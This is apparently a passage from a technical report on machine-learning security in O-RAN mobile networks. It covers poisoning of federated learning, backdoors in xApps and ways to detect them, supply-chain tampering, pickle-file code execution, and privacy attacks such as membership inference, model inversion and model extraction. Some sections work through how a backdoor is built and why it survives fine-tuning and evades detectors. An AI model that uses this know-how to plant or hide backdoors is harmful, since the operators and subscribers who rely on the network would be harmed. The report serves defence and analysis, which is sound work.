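In federated learning, a server sends the current model to every site. Each site trains it on local data and returns only the new weights, which the server combines. Liang and Zhang describe an O-RAN version in which base stations train locally, the near-real-time RIC combines their results, and the non-real-time RIC or SMO combines results from the whole network. This keeps raw data out of a central data lake, but an attacker can instead target the local training or the way updates are combined and distributed.

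The simplest way to combine updates is to average them. Suppose 20 sites take part, and 19 honest ones each want to raise a certain weight by 1. The last site sends −39:

average = (19 × 1 − 39) / 20 = −1

One site has reversed the decision of the other 19. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) confirms that a single malicious participant can destroy a shared model by sending very large updates, and reports that averaging was then the only rule in practical use for combining updates.

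*Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) simulated such attacks on a power-saving application. One large base station stayed on while models at 20 small ones switched them between full operation, sleep and deep sleep. The attacker controlled three of the 20 and tried three methods. The first altered about 5% of the local training data. The second sent false weights from a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to produce convincing imitations. The third trained the local models to perform as badly as possible, with a regularisation term to limit the changes.

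| Attack | Loss of throughput | Loss of energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Altered training data | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| Imitated weights | 36.5% | 28.7% |
| Weights trained to do harm | 69.3% | 79.5% |

False data did the least damage because it affected the model only when the training program happened to select it, and the genuine data counteracted it. An attacker who can send weights directly avoids both limits. They may not have to break into a base station, since the second method needs only the shared model and could use fake participants.

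#### Combining updates more carefully

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that gives outlying updates less influence. Krum, a well-known rule, picks the single update closest on average to all the others. In the example above, it would ignore the −39.

Krum assumes that honest sites send similar updates. *Federated Lightweight Transformer for Network-Layer Cyberattack Detection in O-RAN* (2026) points out that mobile cells often don't, because they differ in their users, traffic and radio conditions. When Zhang and colleagues gave every cell the same conditions, the malicious models stood out on a chart. Under realistic conditions, they were hard to tell from the honest ones. A server could easily mistake a cell beside a stadium for an attacker, and an attacker who knows the rule can keep its updates close to the majority's. Liang and Zhang cite research that defeated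 robust rules with updates designed for that purpose.

All three defences in the simulation restored at least 95% of normal performance when the attacker altered only the training data, even with five malicious sites. Against the imitated weights, Krum was little better than no defence. Against the most harmful attack, Krum restored throughput to at most 74.6% of normal, while an autoencoder used to detect unusual weights reached 81.2%.

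The third defence, based on knowledge distillation, worked best and kept performance at about 94% of normal or better against both weight attacks. Each site has a private model and exchanges a second one with the server. The private model learns from the shared one only if their outputs are similar enough. Zhang and colleagues derive a limit on the share of decisions that an attacker can spoil:

share of spoiled decisions ≤ Θ / E₀

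Θ is the largest difference between the two models' outputs that the site accepts. E₀ is the smallest difference that would change a decision, averaged over the training data. If Θ is 0.02 and E₀ is 0.2, the attacker can spoil at most 10% of decisions. The limit assumes that each site has plenty of local data, spread evenly over the situations it may face. A newly built cell would not have such data. A smaller Θ also reduces how much honest sites can learn from one another.

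Privacy protection can interfere with these checks. Secure aggregation protects each site's data by revealing only the sum of the updates to the server, so the server cannot inspect any single update. Liang and Zhang add that both privacy protection and robust rules take extra computation and communication and can make the model less accurate.

### Tracing and filtering training data

A provenance record shows where each piece of data came from, when it arrived and who changed it. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* suggests keeping a history of model training in a distributed ledger, a shared record that no single party can alter, though this could be too slow for O-RAN's faster loops. Such a record makes it hard for an insider to change the data lake unnoticed. It does not show whether the data was correct when it arrived, so it would preserve the false 300 Mbit/s from a compromised base station. It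 becomes more useful once someone has identified the bad source, because the operator can then find every dataset that includes its reports.

Filtering removes suspicious samples before training. A filter may flag values far from the average of their class, or examples whose labels disagree with those of similar examples. Both methods assume that poisoned samples are rare and look different from genuine ones. A filter would probably catch a few samples at 300 Mbit/s, but it could miss 20% of them at 150 Mbit/s. The slow attack also shifts the average the filter compares against. Filters can also discard genuine data from rare events such as power cuts, which the model may need to learn about.

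*From Telemetry to Intelligence* describes a proposed defence in which one xApp estimates how risky each phone is, another looks for misbehaviour, and an rApp manages the network's response. This could help against a botnet of infected phones, but not if a base station falsifies the reports that the xApps rely on.

Checking reported data against an independent measurement would make poisoning harder. The core network also handles subscribers' traffic, so an operator could compare the core's traffic counts with the volume each base station reports, and an attacker would have to falsify both. This check works for traffic volume but not for signal strength, which only the phone and the base station can measure.

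#### Splitting the data among several models

Another approach limits the effect of poisoned samples that get through. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* tests deep partition aggregation, which splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed calculation on each sample determines which part it goes into, so one poisoned sample can affect only one model.

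With 15 models, the defence kept accuracy at around 80%. The attack caused its intended mistake less than 1% of the time when up to 15% of the data was poisoned, but 28% of the time when 40% was poisoned. Using more models makes each one weaker, because each is trained on less data. With 500 models, accuracy fell to about 50%, and the test used over 200 watt-hours more energy than with 15.

The method guarantees less protection than the results suggest. An attacker has to sway eight of the 15 models to win a vote, so even when all the models would otherwise agree, the method guarantees the right answer only against up to seven poisoned samples. The test used far more than seven, and a better attack might do more damage. The researchers tested the method on a standard set of small photographs instead of radio data, and they note that running many models within the RIC's time limits could be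 difficult.

### Comparing with clean reference data

An operator with trusted data can use it to check new samples or to test a model before deployment. The test would reveal a general loss of accuracy but not a backdoor, unless the test data happened to contain the trigger.

Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, use clean data to remove the trigger before a suspect xApp reads it. This needs no access to the model's code or training data, so it suits a finished xApp from a supplier. The operator first runs the xApp in a controlled test cell and records the measurements. Each record contains eight measurements at 20 points in time, or 160 numbers. Many of these rise and fall together, so the method can describe most of the normal variation with only 20 patterns, which it finds through a calculation called singular value decomposition. In live operation, it keeps only the part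 of each record that fits those patterns:

ŝ = μ + UUᵀ(s − μ)

Here s is the live record, μ is the average clean record, the columns of U are the 20 patterns, and ŝ is the version the xApp reads.

Suppose two measurements, scaled to the same units, normally rise and fall together by equal amounts. A trigger that raises one by 2 and lowers the other by 2 disappears completely, because clean data never varies that way, but a trigger that raises both by 2 passes through unchanged.

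Uddin and colleagues tested the defence on measurements from Colosseum with four kinds of backdoor, including TrojDRL and SleeperNets. When they confined the trigger to unusual patterns, the defence restored the xApp's full performance against all four. When the trigger could also follow normal patterns, the defence worked fully against one backdoor, recovered 22% of the loss caused by another and did almost nothing against the other two. An autoencoder trained on clean data recovered at least 94% of the loss in every case, but it takes more work to prepare.

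TrojDRL almost never worked in MalO-RAN, but it succeeded every time against the undefended xApp here. Much of the difference is probably because this xApp had only two possible actions instead of 21, and because the attacker poisoned half of the training episodes. How easily someone can plant a backdoor seems to depend heavily on the application.

The reference data also has to be clean. When 10% of it contained the attack, recovery for one backdoor fell from 99.9% to zero, because the method had learned the trigger as a normal pattern. If the reference data is old, the defence could treat new but genuine behaviour as suspicious. Even with current data, about 1% of clean records would trigger a false alarm.

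### Retraining after an attack

An operator that discovers poisoning can delete the bad data and retrain the model, provided it knows which data is bad and still has enough good data. After the slow attack on the traffic model, it might have to discard eight months of reports from that cell, and a backup from last month would already be poisoned.

The operator may also have to reselect the model's inputs and retune its training settings. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* cites an experiment in which poisoned data affected both of these choices, as well as the accuracy of the model's predictions. A new model trained on clean data with the old inputs and settings could still perform worse than it should. Starting from the poisoned model's weights is also risky, because a backdoor may survive further training on clean examples.

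An operator that uses an xApp from an outside supplier may have neither the training data nor the means to repeat the training. Uddin and colleagues argue that training a high-performing reinforcement-learning model costs more than a single operator can sustain. The operator could stop the xApp and use the base station's own software while the supplier prepares a replacement.

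## Tampering with models and their supply chain

An attacker could edit a model at the supplier, in the operator's catalogue or on the server that runs it, without having to poison its training data or falsify its measurements. O-RAN relies mainly on digital signatures to protect models. A valid signature shows who supplied a file and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but it doesn't reveal a backdoor inserted before signing.

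### What a deployed model consists of

A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training. The inference code uses them to turn measurements into a prediction, and the configuration sets values such as the handover threshold and the scale of each measurement. The learning code, which usually stays on the training host, produces new parameters.

The table shows how an attacker could alter each part of a traffic-steering model. The T-AIML identifiers come from version 5 of the O-RAN ALLIANCE threat model.

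| Part | Example of tampering | Effect | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Set the weight for cell load to zero | The model sends phones to crowded cells | MP-01 |
| Inference code | Add a rule that rejects one cell | That cell gets no phones, whatever the measurements | MP-02 |
| Learning code | Ignore errors at certain cells | Every future version serves those cells badly | MP-03 |
| Configuration | Change the range for scaling signal strength | The model misreads correct measurements | No separate entry |

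An attacker can mislead a model with a very small configuration change. Suppose the model converts signal strengths from −120 to −40 dBm into numbers from 0 to 1, so that −80 dBm becomes 0.5. If the attacker changes the upper limit to −20 dBm, the same signal becomes 0.4 and the model treats it as weaker than it is.

Retraining on clean data can repair damaged parameters. It can't repair damaged learning code, which would put the fault back each time.

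WG11 lists a lack of integrity checking as a weakness for both kinds of code but not for the parameters file, where a check would be just as useful. WG11 revised the vulnerabilities for its AI threats in version 8.0, so operators should use the newer list.

A backdoor can consist of a few extra numbers. Consider a neural network that hands a phone over when its score is above zero. The attacker adds one unit, an intermediate value in the network, that reads two measurements, a and b, each scaled from 0 to 1:

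h = max(0, a + b − 1.9)

new score = old score − 50h

If a and b never add up to more than 1.9 in ordinary records, h is always zero and the scores are unchanged. When a and b both reach 1, h is 0.1, the score falls by 5, and the phone stays in its cell. An accuracy test would give identical results for the two versions unless it included that combination.

### Building on a pretrained model

Training a model from scratch takes a lot of data and computing power, so a developer may adapt a pretrained model instead, which is called transfer learning. A draft of 3GPP's specification on managing AI models divides training into two stages. "Pre-specialised training" uses data that isn't specific to any one task, and fine-tuning narrows the model to a single task. One pretrained model could therefore end up in several products, from network analytics to functions in the RAN, and any backdoor in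 it could end up in them too (TL-04).

Fine-tuning on clean data may not remove the backdoor. Training adjusts each weight according to how much it affects the error. In the example above, h is zero for every clean record, so its weights have no effect on the error and training does not change them. Some training programs gradually shrink all weights, which could weaken the backdoor. Fine-tuning also disturbs a backdoor more easily if it shares units with the model's normal work.

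A public pretrained model also helps attackers who don't tamper with the supply chain. They can download it and look for inputs that fool it, some of which will also fool the adapted version (TL-03).

### From the supplier to the running network

The package rules in ETSI's version 9.1 predate WG11's AI requirements and treat a model like any other file in an app. The next table shows how the package rules apply to a model.

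| Step | Safeguard | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Development | The supplier certifies the package (PKG-1) | Where a pretrained model came from and what data trained it |
| Packaging | The supplier signs every file (PKG-4) and keeps a change log (PKG-15) | Whether the model already had a backdoor |
| Arrival | The SMO checks the signatures and the operator tests for known vulnerabilities (PKG-5 to PKG-7a) | How the model reacts to unusual inputs |
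| Catalogue | Only authorised users have access (PKG-11), and the operator protects the packages' integrity (PKG-10) | Whether someone with signing rights approved a bad model |
| Deployment | The O-Cloud checks both signatures (OCLOUD-PKG-1) | Whether the approved model is safe to use |
| Update | The same checks apply again (SU-1) | Whether the new parameters changed the model's behaviour |

These safeguards cover a model that arrives inside an app package. The non-real-time RIC can also train a model after the operator has admitted the app, and no supplier has signed the resulting parameters. An attacker who gained access to a poorly protected maintenance interface (SC-05) might be able to replace a model without changing the app package.

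In 2024, the O-RAN ALLIANCE added requirements for model integrity and for authenticating and authorising access to models. The operator could meet the integrity requirement by signing each model it trains and having the RIC check the signature whenever it loads a model.

According to the O-RAN ALLIANCE, version 15.0 of the requirements, from July 2026, strengthened the rules on unauthorised installation, rollback and failed updates. Rollback is harder to manage for models than for ordinary software because an old version may have a known flaw but may also be the last good copy from before the model was retrained on poisoned data. A list of approved older versions would let the operator return to that copy while blocking the rest.

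### Why a valid signature isn't enough

The supplier signs a hash of the model file, a short code calculated from the file that almost certainly changes if anyone alters it. The operator recalculates the hash from the file it received and checks it against the signature. This check doesn't involve running the model, so it can't detect a backdoor that was already in the file when the supplier signed it.

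A dishonest supplier could use its real key to sign a backdoored xApp like the one in the MalO-RAN experiment, and the xApp would pass every signature check in the table. The same could happen if an honest supplier unknowingly built its xApp on a backdoored pretrained model.

ETSI also requires that an operator be able to attest an app, from the hardware through the virtualisation layer to the app itself (REQ-SEC-OCLOUD-COT-2). Attestation compares measurements of the running software with expected values, which could reveal that someone had replaced the model on the server. But if the expected value came from a file that was already backdoored, that file would pass the check.

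Signatures are still useful because they prevent an intruder from quietly editing parameters in the catalogue and identify the supplier of a bad model. The hash also lets an operator find every copy of that model. ENISA's *AI/ML security in mobile telecommunication networks* (2024) similarly argues that conventional security works against threats to the systems around a model but addresses only some of the threats specific to AI. The report also advises operators to verify the sources of their data and models.

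Katsis and colleagues name four further ways to verify a model whose workings the buyer can't see:

- **Reproducible builds** let someone else repeat the process and compare the results. For a model, this requires the training data, and small differences in how processors round numbers can produce a different file even when nobody has cheated.
- **Benchmark datasets** show how well the model performs on known cases, which may not include the trigger.
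- **Training metadata** describes how the supplier trained the model, but the buyer has to trust the supplier's account.
- **Watermarks** are hidden patterns that identify a model's origin. A watermark may survive fine-tuning, whereas a signature stops matching as soon as one parameter changes.

A watermark, like a signature, indicates a model's origin rather than its safety, and an attacker may be able to remove it. In February 2026, WG11 added watermark stripping to the list of threats in its AI study, according to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *71 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since November 2025*.

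### What a bill of materials lists

ETSI requires the software bill of materials with every delivery to have at least seven fields (REQ-SBOM-002): the supplier, the component's name, its version, any other identifiers, its dependencies, the list's author and a timestamp. The list only needs to cover the top level of components, plus a second level for open-source software.

For a traffic-steering xApp, the list might include a machine-learning library and the software that handles messages. A supplier could also enter a pretrained model as a component, but the required fields don't cover the datasets, labels or training settings, or how many times the model has been retrained. ETSI notes that the list doesn't protect against deliberately inserted vulnerabilities that nobody has reported yet.

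An AI bill of materials for an xApp could list the pretrained model's hash, the name and source of each dataset, and the code and settings of every training run. If researchers later found a backdoor in a public pretrained model, an operator could search these records to find every xApp built on it. However, the supplier writes the records and could leave out a dataset by mistake or on purpose.

Standard formats for these records already exist. Two of the three formats ETSI accepts for the software list, CycloneDX and SPDX, have newer versions with fields for AI models and datasets. ETSI's rules don't require suppliers to fill in those fields, and the O-RAN ALLIANCE's summaries of the two 2026 versions of its requirements mention no AI bill of materials. The closest addition is in version 14.0, which the O-RAN ALLIANCE says refined the rules on software lists and introduced checks on AI model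 dependencies. "Dependencies" could mean software libraries, pretrained models or both. Until O-RAN requires a full record, an operator that wants one has to ask for it in the contract.

### Model files that run code

Developers have long saved models in Python's pickle format, which can include instructions to call functions when a program loads the file. An attacker can use this to run malicious code before the model makes its first prediction. Inside an xApp, that code could use the xApp's certificate and its access to the shared database. The O-RAN ALLIANCE covers malicious code in a model under SC-02 and SC-03.

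The safetensors format avoids this problem by storing only the numbers and a description of them. ONNX, another common format, also stores the model's calculations, normally using a standard set of operations. Neither format would stop the backdoor in the earlier example, which consists only of ordinary numbers and standard calculations.

ETSI's version 9.1 sets the format of the app package but not of a model file inside it. An operator could ask suppliers for a format that doesn't run code, and could convert older files on an isolated machine before admitting them.

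### Looking for backdoors

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a well-chosen trigger. If the trigger occurs in one record in a million, a test with 100,000 randomly chosen records has about a 90% chance of missing it:

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.90

An attacker can also choose a combination of input values that never occurs naturally. Trying every combination is impossible, since an xApp that reads 160 numbers, each with only ten possible values, has 10¹⁶⁰ possible inputs.

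Inspecting the model can work better. Fine-Pruning removes units that stay inactive on clean data, so it would probably remove h from the example above. Neural Cleanse looks for an unusually small input change that makes a model produce the same output every time. Uddin and colleagues point out that such methods need access to the model's internals or its training data, which a buyer may not have.

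Their own system, ORAN-DEFEND, instead looks for the trigger in live measurements. The defence described earlier removes whatever doesn't fit the normal patterns in clean data, and the size of the removed part also serves as a warning sign:

ρ = ‖s − ŝ‖

Here, s is the live record and ŝ is its cleaned version. The system raises an alarm when ρ is higher than its value for 99% of the clean records.

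Uddin and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a record with a trigger higher than one without. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the trigger consisted only of unusual patterns, the detector's AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00 for all four kinds of backdoor.

Q-Incept is a backdoor that an attacker plants by adding invented experiences to the stored training data. The detector did much worse when the trigger also followed normal patterns. This version of the trigger lowered the data rate and raised the error rate, much as poor coverage would. The table shows how much of each trigger lay outside the normal patterns and how well the detector did.

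| Backdoor | Share of trigger outside normal patterns | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.53 |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.52 |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 0.62 |

For example, suppose two measurements normally rise and fall together, and a trigger raises only the first, by 2. This is the same as raising both by 1, as happens normally, then raising the first by another 1 and lowering the second by 1. The detector registers only this second, abnormal change, which has length √2. The whole trigger has length 2, so the share is √2/2, or about 71%.

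For some backdoors, records with the trigger scored lower than clean ones because the trigger made them look more typical. In those cases, lowering the alarm threshold would produce more false alarms without catching the attack.

A small neural network did far better, with an AUROC of 1.00 for all four backdoors. It used features such as the ratios between measurements and whether their values were physically consistent. The triggers therefore left detectable traces, but such a classifier learns from both clean and triggered records, and an operator wouldn't have examples of a trigger it doesn't know about.

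ORAN-DEFEND also can't clear an xApp before admission, because it has nothing to detect until the trigger appears. Uddin and colleagues left testing on a live RIC for future work. An operator would do better to negotiate access to inspect the model, monitor its inputs in operation, and limit what it can do if both checks fail.

### Tampered accelerators

Accelerators are chips, such as graphics processors, that perform a model's calculations faster than an ordinary processor. The O-RAN ALLIANCE warns that a backdoor in one can compromise an AI system even if the system's software and data are secure (SC-04).

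Changing a single bit can be enough to tamper with a model. Computers often store a parameter as a 32-bit number, and flipping one particular bit of 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. If the chip flips the bit during the calculation, the model file on disk stays the same and its signature remains valid.

ETSI requires each accelerator to have a unique identity (REQ-SEC-AAL-3), which helps operators notice a swapped device. It also requires limits on which memory an app can reach (AAL-5) and requires memory to be securely cleared between uses (AAL-1 and AAL-2). These rules mainly protect against other apps on the same device and offer little protection against a chip that was malicious when it left the factory.

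Rules for the factory are weaker. ETSI only recommends buying from vendors who can demonstrate a secure supply chain (AAL-4), and suggests an audit that could cover where components come from and how the vendor detects counterfeits. According to the O-RAN ALLIANCE, WG11 removed its supply-chain controls for accelerators in version 14.0. The alliance's 2026 overview lists accelerator protection among the areas that still need more specifications.

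WG11's threat entry SC-04 also has a gap, since version 5 doesn't list accelerator firmware among the affected assets, although the entries on energy and latency attacks do. An operator could check an accelerator by running a sample of its inputs on an ordinary processor and comparing the outputs. This would catch a chip that often miscalculates, but probably not one that miscalculates only after a rare trigger.

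### Who answers for a retrained model

Suppose a vendor supplies a traffic-steering model, an integrator fine-tunes it for a country, and the operator retrains it every month. After a year, phones start moving to the wrong cells. The fault could have come from any of the three parties, and the vendor's signature no longer matches the parameters in use.

The 3GPP draft treats a retrained model as a new version. The types of input and output stay the same, so the new version should fit into the same xApp. However, its parameter values may differ, so it may not make the same decisions.

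Definitions don't fully settle who is responsible for a model. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) defines a model provider as a company that develops, trains and distributes foundational or fine-tuned models. The vendor fits this definition, and the integrator probably does too. An operator that retrains a model only for its own network may not, because it doesn't distribute the model, even though it made the latest change.

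Under PKG-7c, the supplier must fix vulnerabilities that the operator finds, but a supplier could reasonably refuse to fix a fault that appeared only after someone else retrained its model. WG11's list of duties does not resolve this either.

A contract could fill the gap by making each company responsible for its own changes. A company that retrains the model would test and sign the new version, record the data and settings it used, and keep a copy of the version it received. If a fault appeared, the companies could run all the saved versions on the same measurements to find the first one that made the wrong decision. If vendors object to handing over copies that others could study or reuse, an independent laboratory could hold them.

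## Leakage of models and subscriber data

A vendor that hands over a copy of its model may expose both the model's design and information about the subscribers in its training data. The measurements that pass through a RIC can also reveal information about subscribers. These leaks don't disrupt service, so an operator may never notice them.

### What RIC data reveals about subscribers

Names and account details normally stay in the core network, but the RAN holds measurements for individual phones, such as throughput, packet delay and movement between cells. It may also hold data on which applications people use. *Research Report on Data Privacy-Preserving Techniques for O-RAN* (Adharapurapu, Shah and colleagues, 2026) explains how such records can identify someone. An insider might see that a phone spends its nights in one cell and its working days in another, and match this pattern to a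 known home and workplace or to social media posts.

Employees of Rakuten, Nokia and Qualcomm wrote the report, and it represents only their views, although the O-RAN ALLIANCE's research group published it. The report describes the data it studies as "non-personal", a label that hardly fits a record someone can trace to a person. Elsewhere it acknowledges that O-RAN data includes personal information covered by the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

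Phones use temporary identifiers, which make tracking harder. The O-RAN ALLIANCE warns that a malicious xApp could match these identifiers across different parts of the RAN and follow one phone (T-NEAR-RT-01). It has more chances to do this over E2 than over A1, because the faster loop exchanges identifiers more often. If an A1 policy tells an xApp to prioritise a certain phone, whoever controls the xApp also learns that an important person is nearby. An attacker in the non-real-time RIC could issue a false policy that isolates a phone on its own radio beam to locate it (T-xApp-04).

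The data crosses from one company's control to another's at three interfaces.

| Interface | Sensitive data | Where it could leak |
|---|---|---|
| E2 | Measurements and identifiers of individual phones | An xApp forwards them to an outside service |
| A1 | Extra information for xApps, which can include locations | An app passes it to a cloud analytics company, which stores it for years |
| Y1 | Analytics, which can include a phone's coordinates | An outside user receives more than it should, or passes the data on |

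Encryption and authentication protect the data only until an authorised recipient has it. The RIC has no prior information about its Y1 users and relies on the access tokens they present. One wrong setting on the token server could therefore give coordinates to a company that needs only cell loads. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* notes that researchers had tested Y1 less thoroughly than A1.

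### Membership inference

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in a model's training data. A model's predictions often have higher confidence scores for records it was trained on. If the scores are typically 99% for training records and 80% for similar new ones, a 90% threshold would separate many of them.

To find a good threshold, the attacker trains "shadow" models on similar data, knowing which records went into each. Habler and colleagues point out that this requires the target's confidence scores and some knowledge of its training data. An attacker who has the model itself can also check how strongly a record would change its weights. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) explains that training records usually cause smaller changes, because the model has already adjusted to them.

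A successful attack on an xApp might show that a certain phone was in the cell around a clinic when the operator collected the data. However, an attacker who already has a record with a time and place would learn little more.

The closest experiments used radio signals instead of RIC data. *Over-the-Air Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Threats* (Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu, 2020) describes an attack on a model that recognises devices by small differences in their signals. The attacker listened to the radio spectrum, trained a substitute model and identified training signals with a success rate above 88%, depending on the waveform and channel. In a follow-up, *Membership Inference Attack and Defense for Wireless Signal Classifiers with Deep Learning* (Shi and Sagduyu, 2021), the defender reduced the attack's accuracy by simulating the attack and misleading the attacker. RIC measurements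 contain less detail than raw signals, so these results may not apply to RIC data.

A membership inference attack with a high success rate can still produce mostly false matches when few of the candidate records were in the training data. For example, if 100 of 10,000 candidates were in the training data and the attack is right 88% of the time for both members and non-members, it would correctly flag 88 records and wrongly flag 1,188. Only about 7% of the flagged records would be members.

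### Model inversion

Model inversion infers training data from a model. An attacker who can only query the model adjusts an input after each output to maximise the model's confidence in a chosen answer. An attacker with the model's weights can calculate which adjustments to make, and usually gets closer to the training data. The O-RAN ALLIANCE names overfitting, in which a model memorises particular examples, as a weakness that makes inversion easier.

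The privacy risk of model inversion depends on what the model's labels represent. If a model labels cells "busy" or "quiet", inversion would produce a description of a typical busy cell, which is hardly private. If each label identifies one subscriber's phone, inversion could reveal that phone's typical behaviour.

Federated learning, in which sites share model updates instead of raw data, can leak training data more directly. Suppose a site trains a linear model, score = w·x + b, on a single record and sends the gradient, which shows how the loss L changes with each weight. If e is how quickly the loss changes with the score, then:

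∂L/∂wᵢ = e × xᵢ and ∂L/∂b = e

Dividing the first by the second gives xᵢ, the original measurement. If the two numbers are −0.12 and −0.2, the measurement was 0.6. With hundreds of records in each update, the same division gives only a weighted average of their measurements, so large batches offer some protection.

*PrivSev*, a survey by Nelufule, Siphambili and Shadung of 42 articles on privacy-preserving AI for O-RAN, reports that one group carried out real inversion attacks but gives no success rate. There is therefore little basis for estimating how much an attacker could recover from a working xApp.

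### Copying a model through its answers

In model extraction, the attacker collects a model's inputs and outputs and trains a copy on them. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a general machine-learning paper, explains that this is easier when the model returns confidence scores rather than plain labels, because each answer contains more information.

The linear handover model described earlier has ten weights and a constant. An attacker who sees exact scores can find all 11 numbers from 11 well-chosen inputs by solving the resulting equations. If the attacker sees only yes-or-no answers, each one gives at most one bit of information. Finding the ratios between the 11 numbers to about three decimal places takes roughly 100 bits, so the attacker would need at least about 100 answers, and probably many more.

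Two common defences against model theft, hiding the model's confidence scores and limiting queries, do little against a malicious xApp that can read the RIC's database. The xApp doesn't need to send queries, because the network supplies the inputs. If the target model makes one decision a second, the attacker can collect 86,400 examples a day.

The copying experiment described earlier, from *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, worked this way and needed only final labels, not confidence scores. The attacker trained several types of model on the same examples, stopped training each when it no longer improved, and kept the one that most closely matched the target model.

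A competitor could use such a copy to avoid the cost of developing its own model. An attacker could use it to prepare evasion attacks, and even a leak that reveals only the original's model type can make evasion much easier, because the attacker can then give the copy the same design. With input changes of up to 0.1, attacks prepared on a copy with the same design reduced the xApp's accuracy to 22.0%, while attacks prepared on copies with four other designs reduced it only to between 70.7% and 97.2%.

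### Energy use and delay

An attacker may be able to learn a model's design from how long it takes to run or how much power it uses. *ScalO-RAN* (2023) measured the running times of O-RAN applications and found that they depend heavily on the model's size and structure, including the number of layers. The paper aimed to help operators allocate computing power, but an attacker could use the same relationship. In the interference experiments described earlier, the control loop took almost ten times as long with the spectrogram model as with the other model, so timing alone would have been enough to tell them apart.

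An attacker can learn less about the data from delay. A simple neural network performs the same calculations for every input, although a decision tree may reach some answers in fewer steps. An operator could hide such differences by releasing every answer after a fixed time, but every decision would then take as long as the slowest one.

*FLINT* (2026) comes closest to demonstrating model leakage on a mobile network. The attacker only listens to 5G radio signals, decodes the messages that schedule each phone's transmissions, and infers the design of a model that devices are training through federated learning. The size of the model updates gives a clue to the design, even if the attacker can't read their contents. For example, a model with a million 32-bit parameters produces an uncompressed update of 4 megabytes. The method wouldn't work on updates that base stations send to a RIC by cable.

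Evidence of leaks through power use comes from outside mobile networks. *GATEBLEED* (2025) exploits power gating, which switches off an idle AI accelerator inside a processor core to save energy. The accelerator takes time to wake up, so the delay can reveal whether someone has used it recently. xApps that share a server might be exposed to a similar attack, but an operator could prevent it by giving sensitive models their own processors.

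### Limiting what an output reveals

Differential privacy adds random noise so that an output reveals little about any one person. Let D₁ and D₂ be two datasets that differ only in whether they include one person's data, and let K be the calculation with noise. For every set of possible outputs S:

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, removing one person's data changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance, δ. A smaller ε gives more privacy. Adharapurapu and colleagues use the stricter version without δ and define it for one "element" of the data. If that element is a single measurement, a phone that contributes thousands of measurements gets much less protection than the value of ε suggests.

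Suppose an operator publishes the number of users in a cell with ε = 0.5. One person can change the count by at most 1, so the operator adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, with this scale:

scale = 1 / 0.5 = 2

The noise is between −6 and 6 about 95% of the time, which is an error of at most 1.2% for a cell with 500 users. If a cell has only 3 users, the published count could easily be 0 or 8, and it would be below zero about 11% of the time. The noise makes the small count useless, but that count would also reveal the most about a person if it were published without noise.

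Repeated counts weaken the protection, because an attacker can average out the noise. In the basic calculation, the values of ε add up. Sixty counts at ε = 0.5 give a total of 30, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 10 trillion. To keep the total at 0.5, each count would need noise of scale 120, which would make even a count of 500 users unreliable. A RIC that published a count every 10 milliseconds would publish sixty in 0.6 seconds. Better accounting methods reduce the noise needed, but differential privacy still suits an hourly report far better than a live feed.

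An operator can also add the noise during training, which limits membership inference against the finished model. Adharapurapu and colleagues recommend adding it to the updates in federated learning rather than to the raw data, because this usually preserves more accuracy. Nelufule and colleagues describe an O-RAN experiment by El-Hajj and colleagues that used federated learning with differential privacy (ε = 2) to decide when distributed units should sleep. The system cut energy use by 32% and met near-real-time limits.

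The value of ε matters more than the label "differentially private". *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a contest on genetic data with one setting at ε = 200. At that value, adding or removing one record can change the probability of an output by a factor of about 10⁸⁷, which is no meaningful guarantee.

### Comparing four ways to protect data

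Adharapurapu and colleagues compare differential privacy with federated learning and two cryptographic methods. Homomorphic encryption lets an app compute on data without decrypting it. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without sharing their data. The table's last column draws on their comparison and on the limits of the near-real-time loop.

| Technique | What it protects | Delay | Fit with near-real-time control |
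|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Individuals whose data contributed to an output | Some for each query, and slower training | Good for training, poor for decisions about one phone |
| Federated learning | Raw data, which stays at each site | Mostly during training | Good, because training happens outside the loop |
| Homomorphic encryption | Data from the app that processes it | Milliseconds to several seconds per operation | Possible for simple models in slower loops |
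| Secure multi-party computation | Each party's data from the others | Depends on how often the parties must exchange messages | Poor, better for joint planning by operators |

The report contains no measurements from an O-RAN network, and its authors leave such tests to future work.

#### Homomorphic encryption

The base station would encrypt its measurements and keep the private key, so the xApp's developer would never see the measurements. The xApp would calculate an encrypted decision and return it to the base station, which would decrypt it.

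Each multiplication adds noise to the encrypted data, and too much noise makes it impossible to decrypt. Somewhat homomorphic schemes allow a limited number of multiplications, each taking from about a millisecond to tens of milliseconds. Fully homomorphic schemes remove the limit with a step called bootstrapping, which reduces the noise but takes from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds. One bootstrapping step could use up the whole 1-second loop. These schemes also can't directly calculate some functions common in neural networks, so the networks need changes that may make them less accurate.

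Fully homomorphic encryption also typically makes data 100 to 10,000 times larger. The 3.5 megabits per second of E2 traffic that Groen and colleagues measured for 10 phones would grow to at least 350 megabits per second. Packing many values into each ciphertext reduces this growth. The base station could also send data with ordinary encryption and have the RIC convert it to the homomorphic form.

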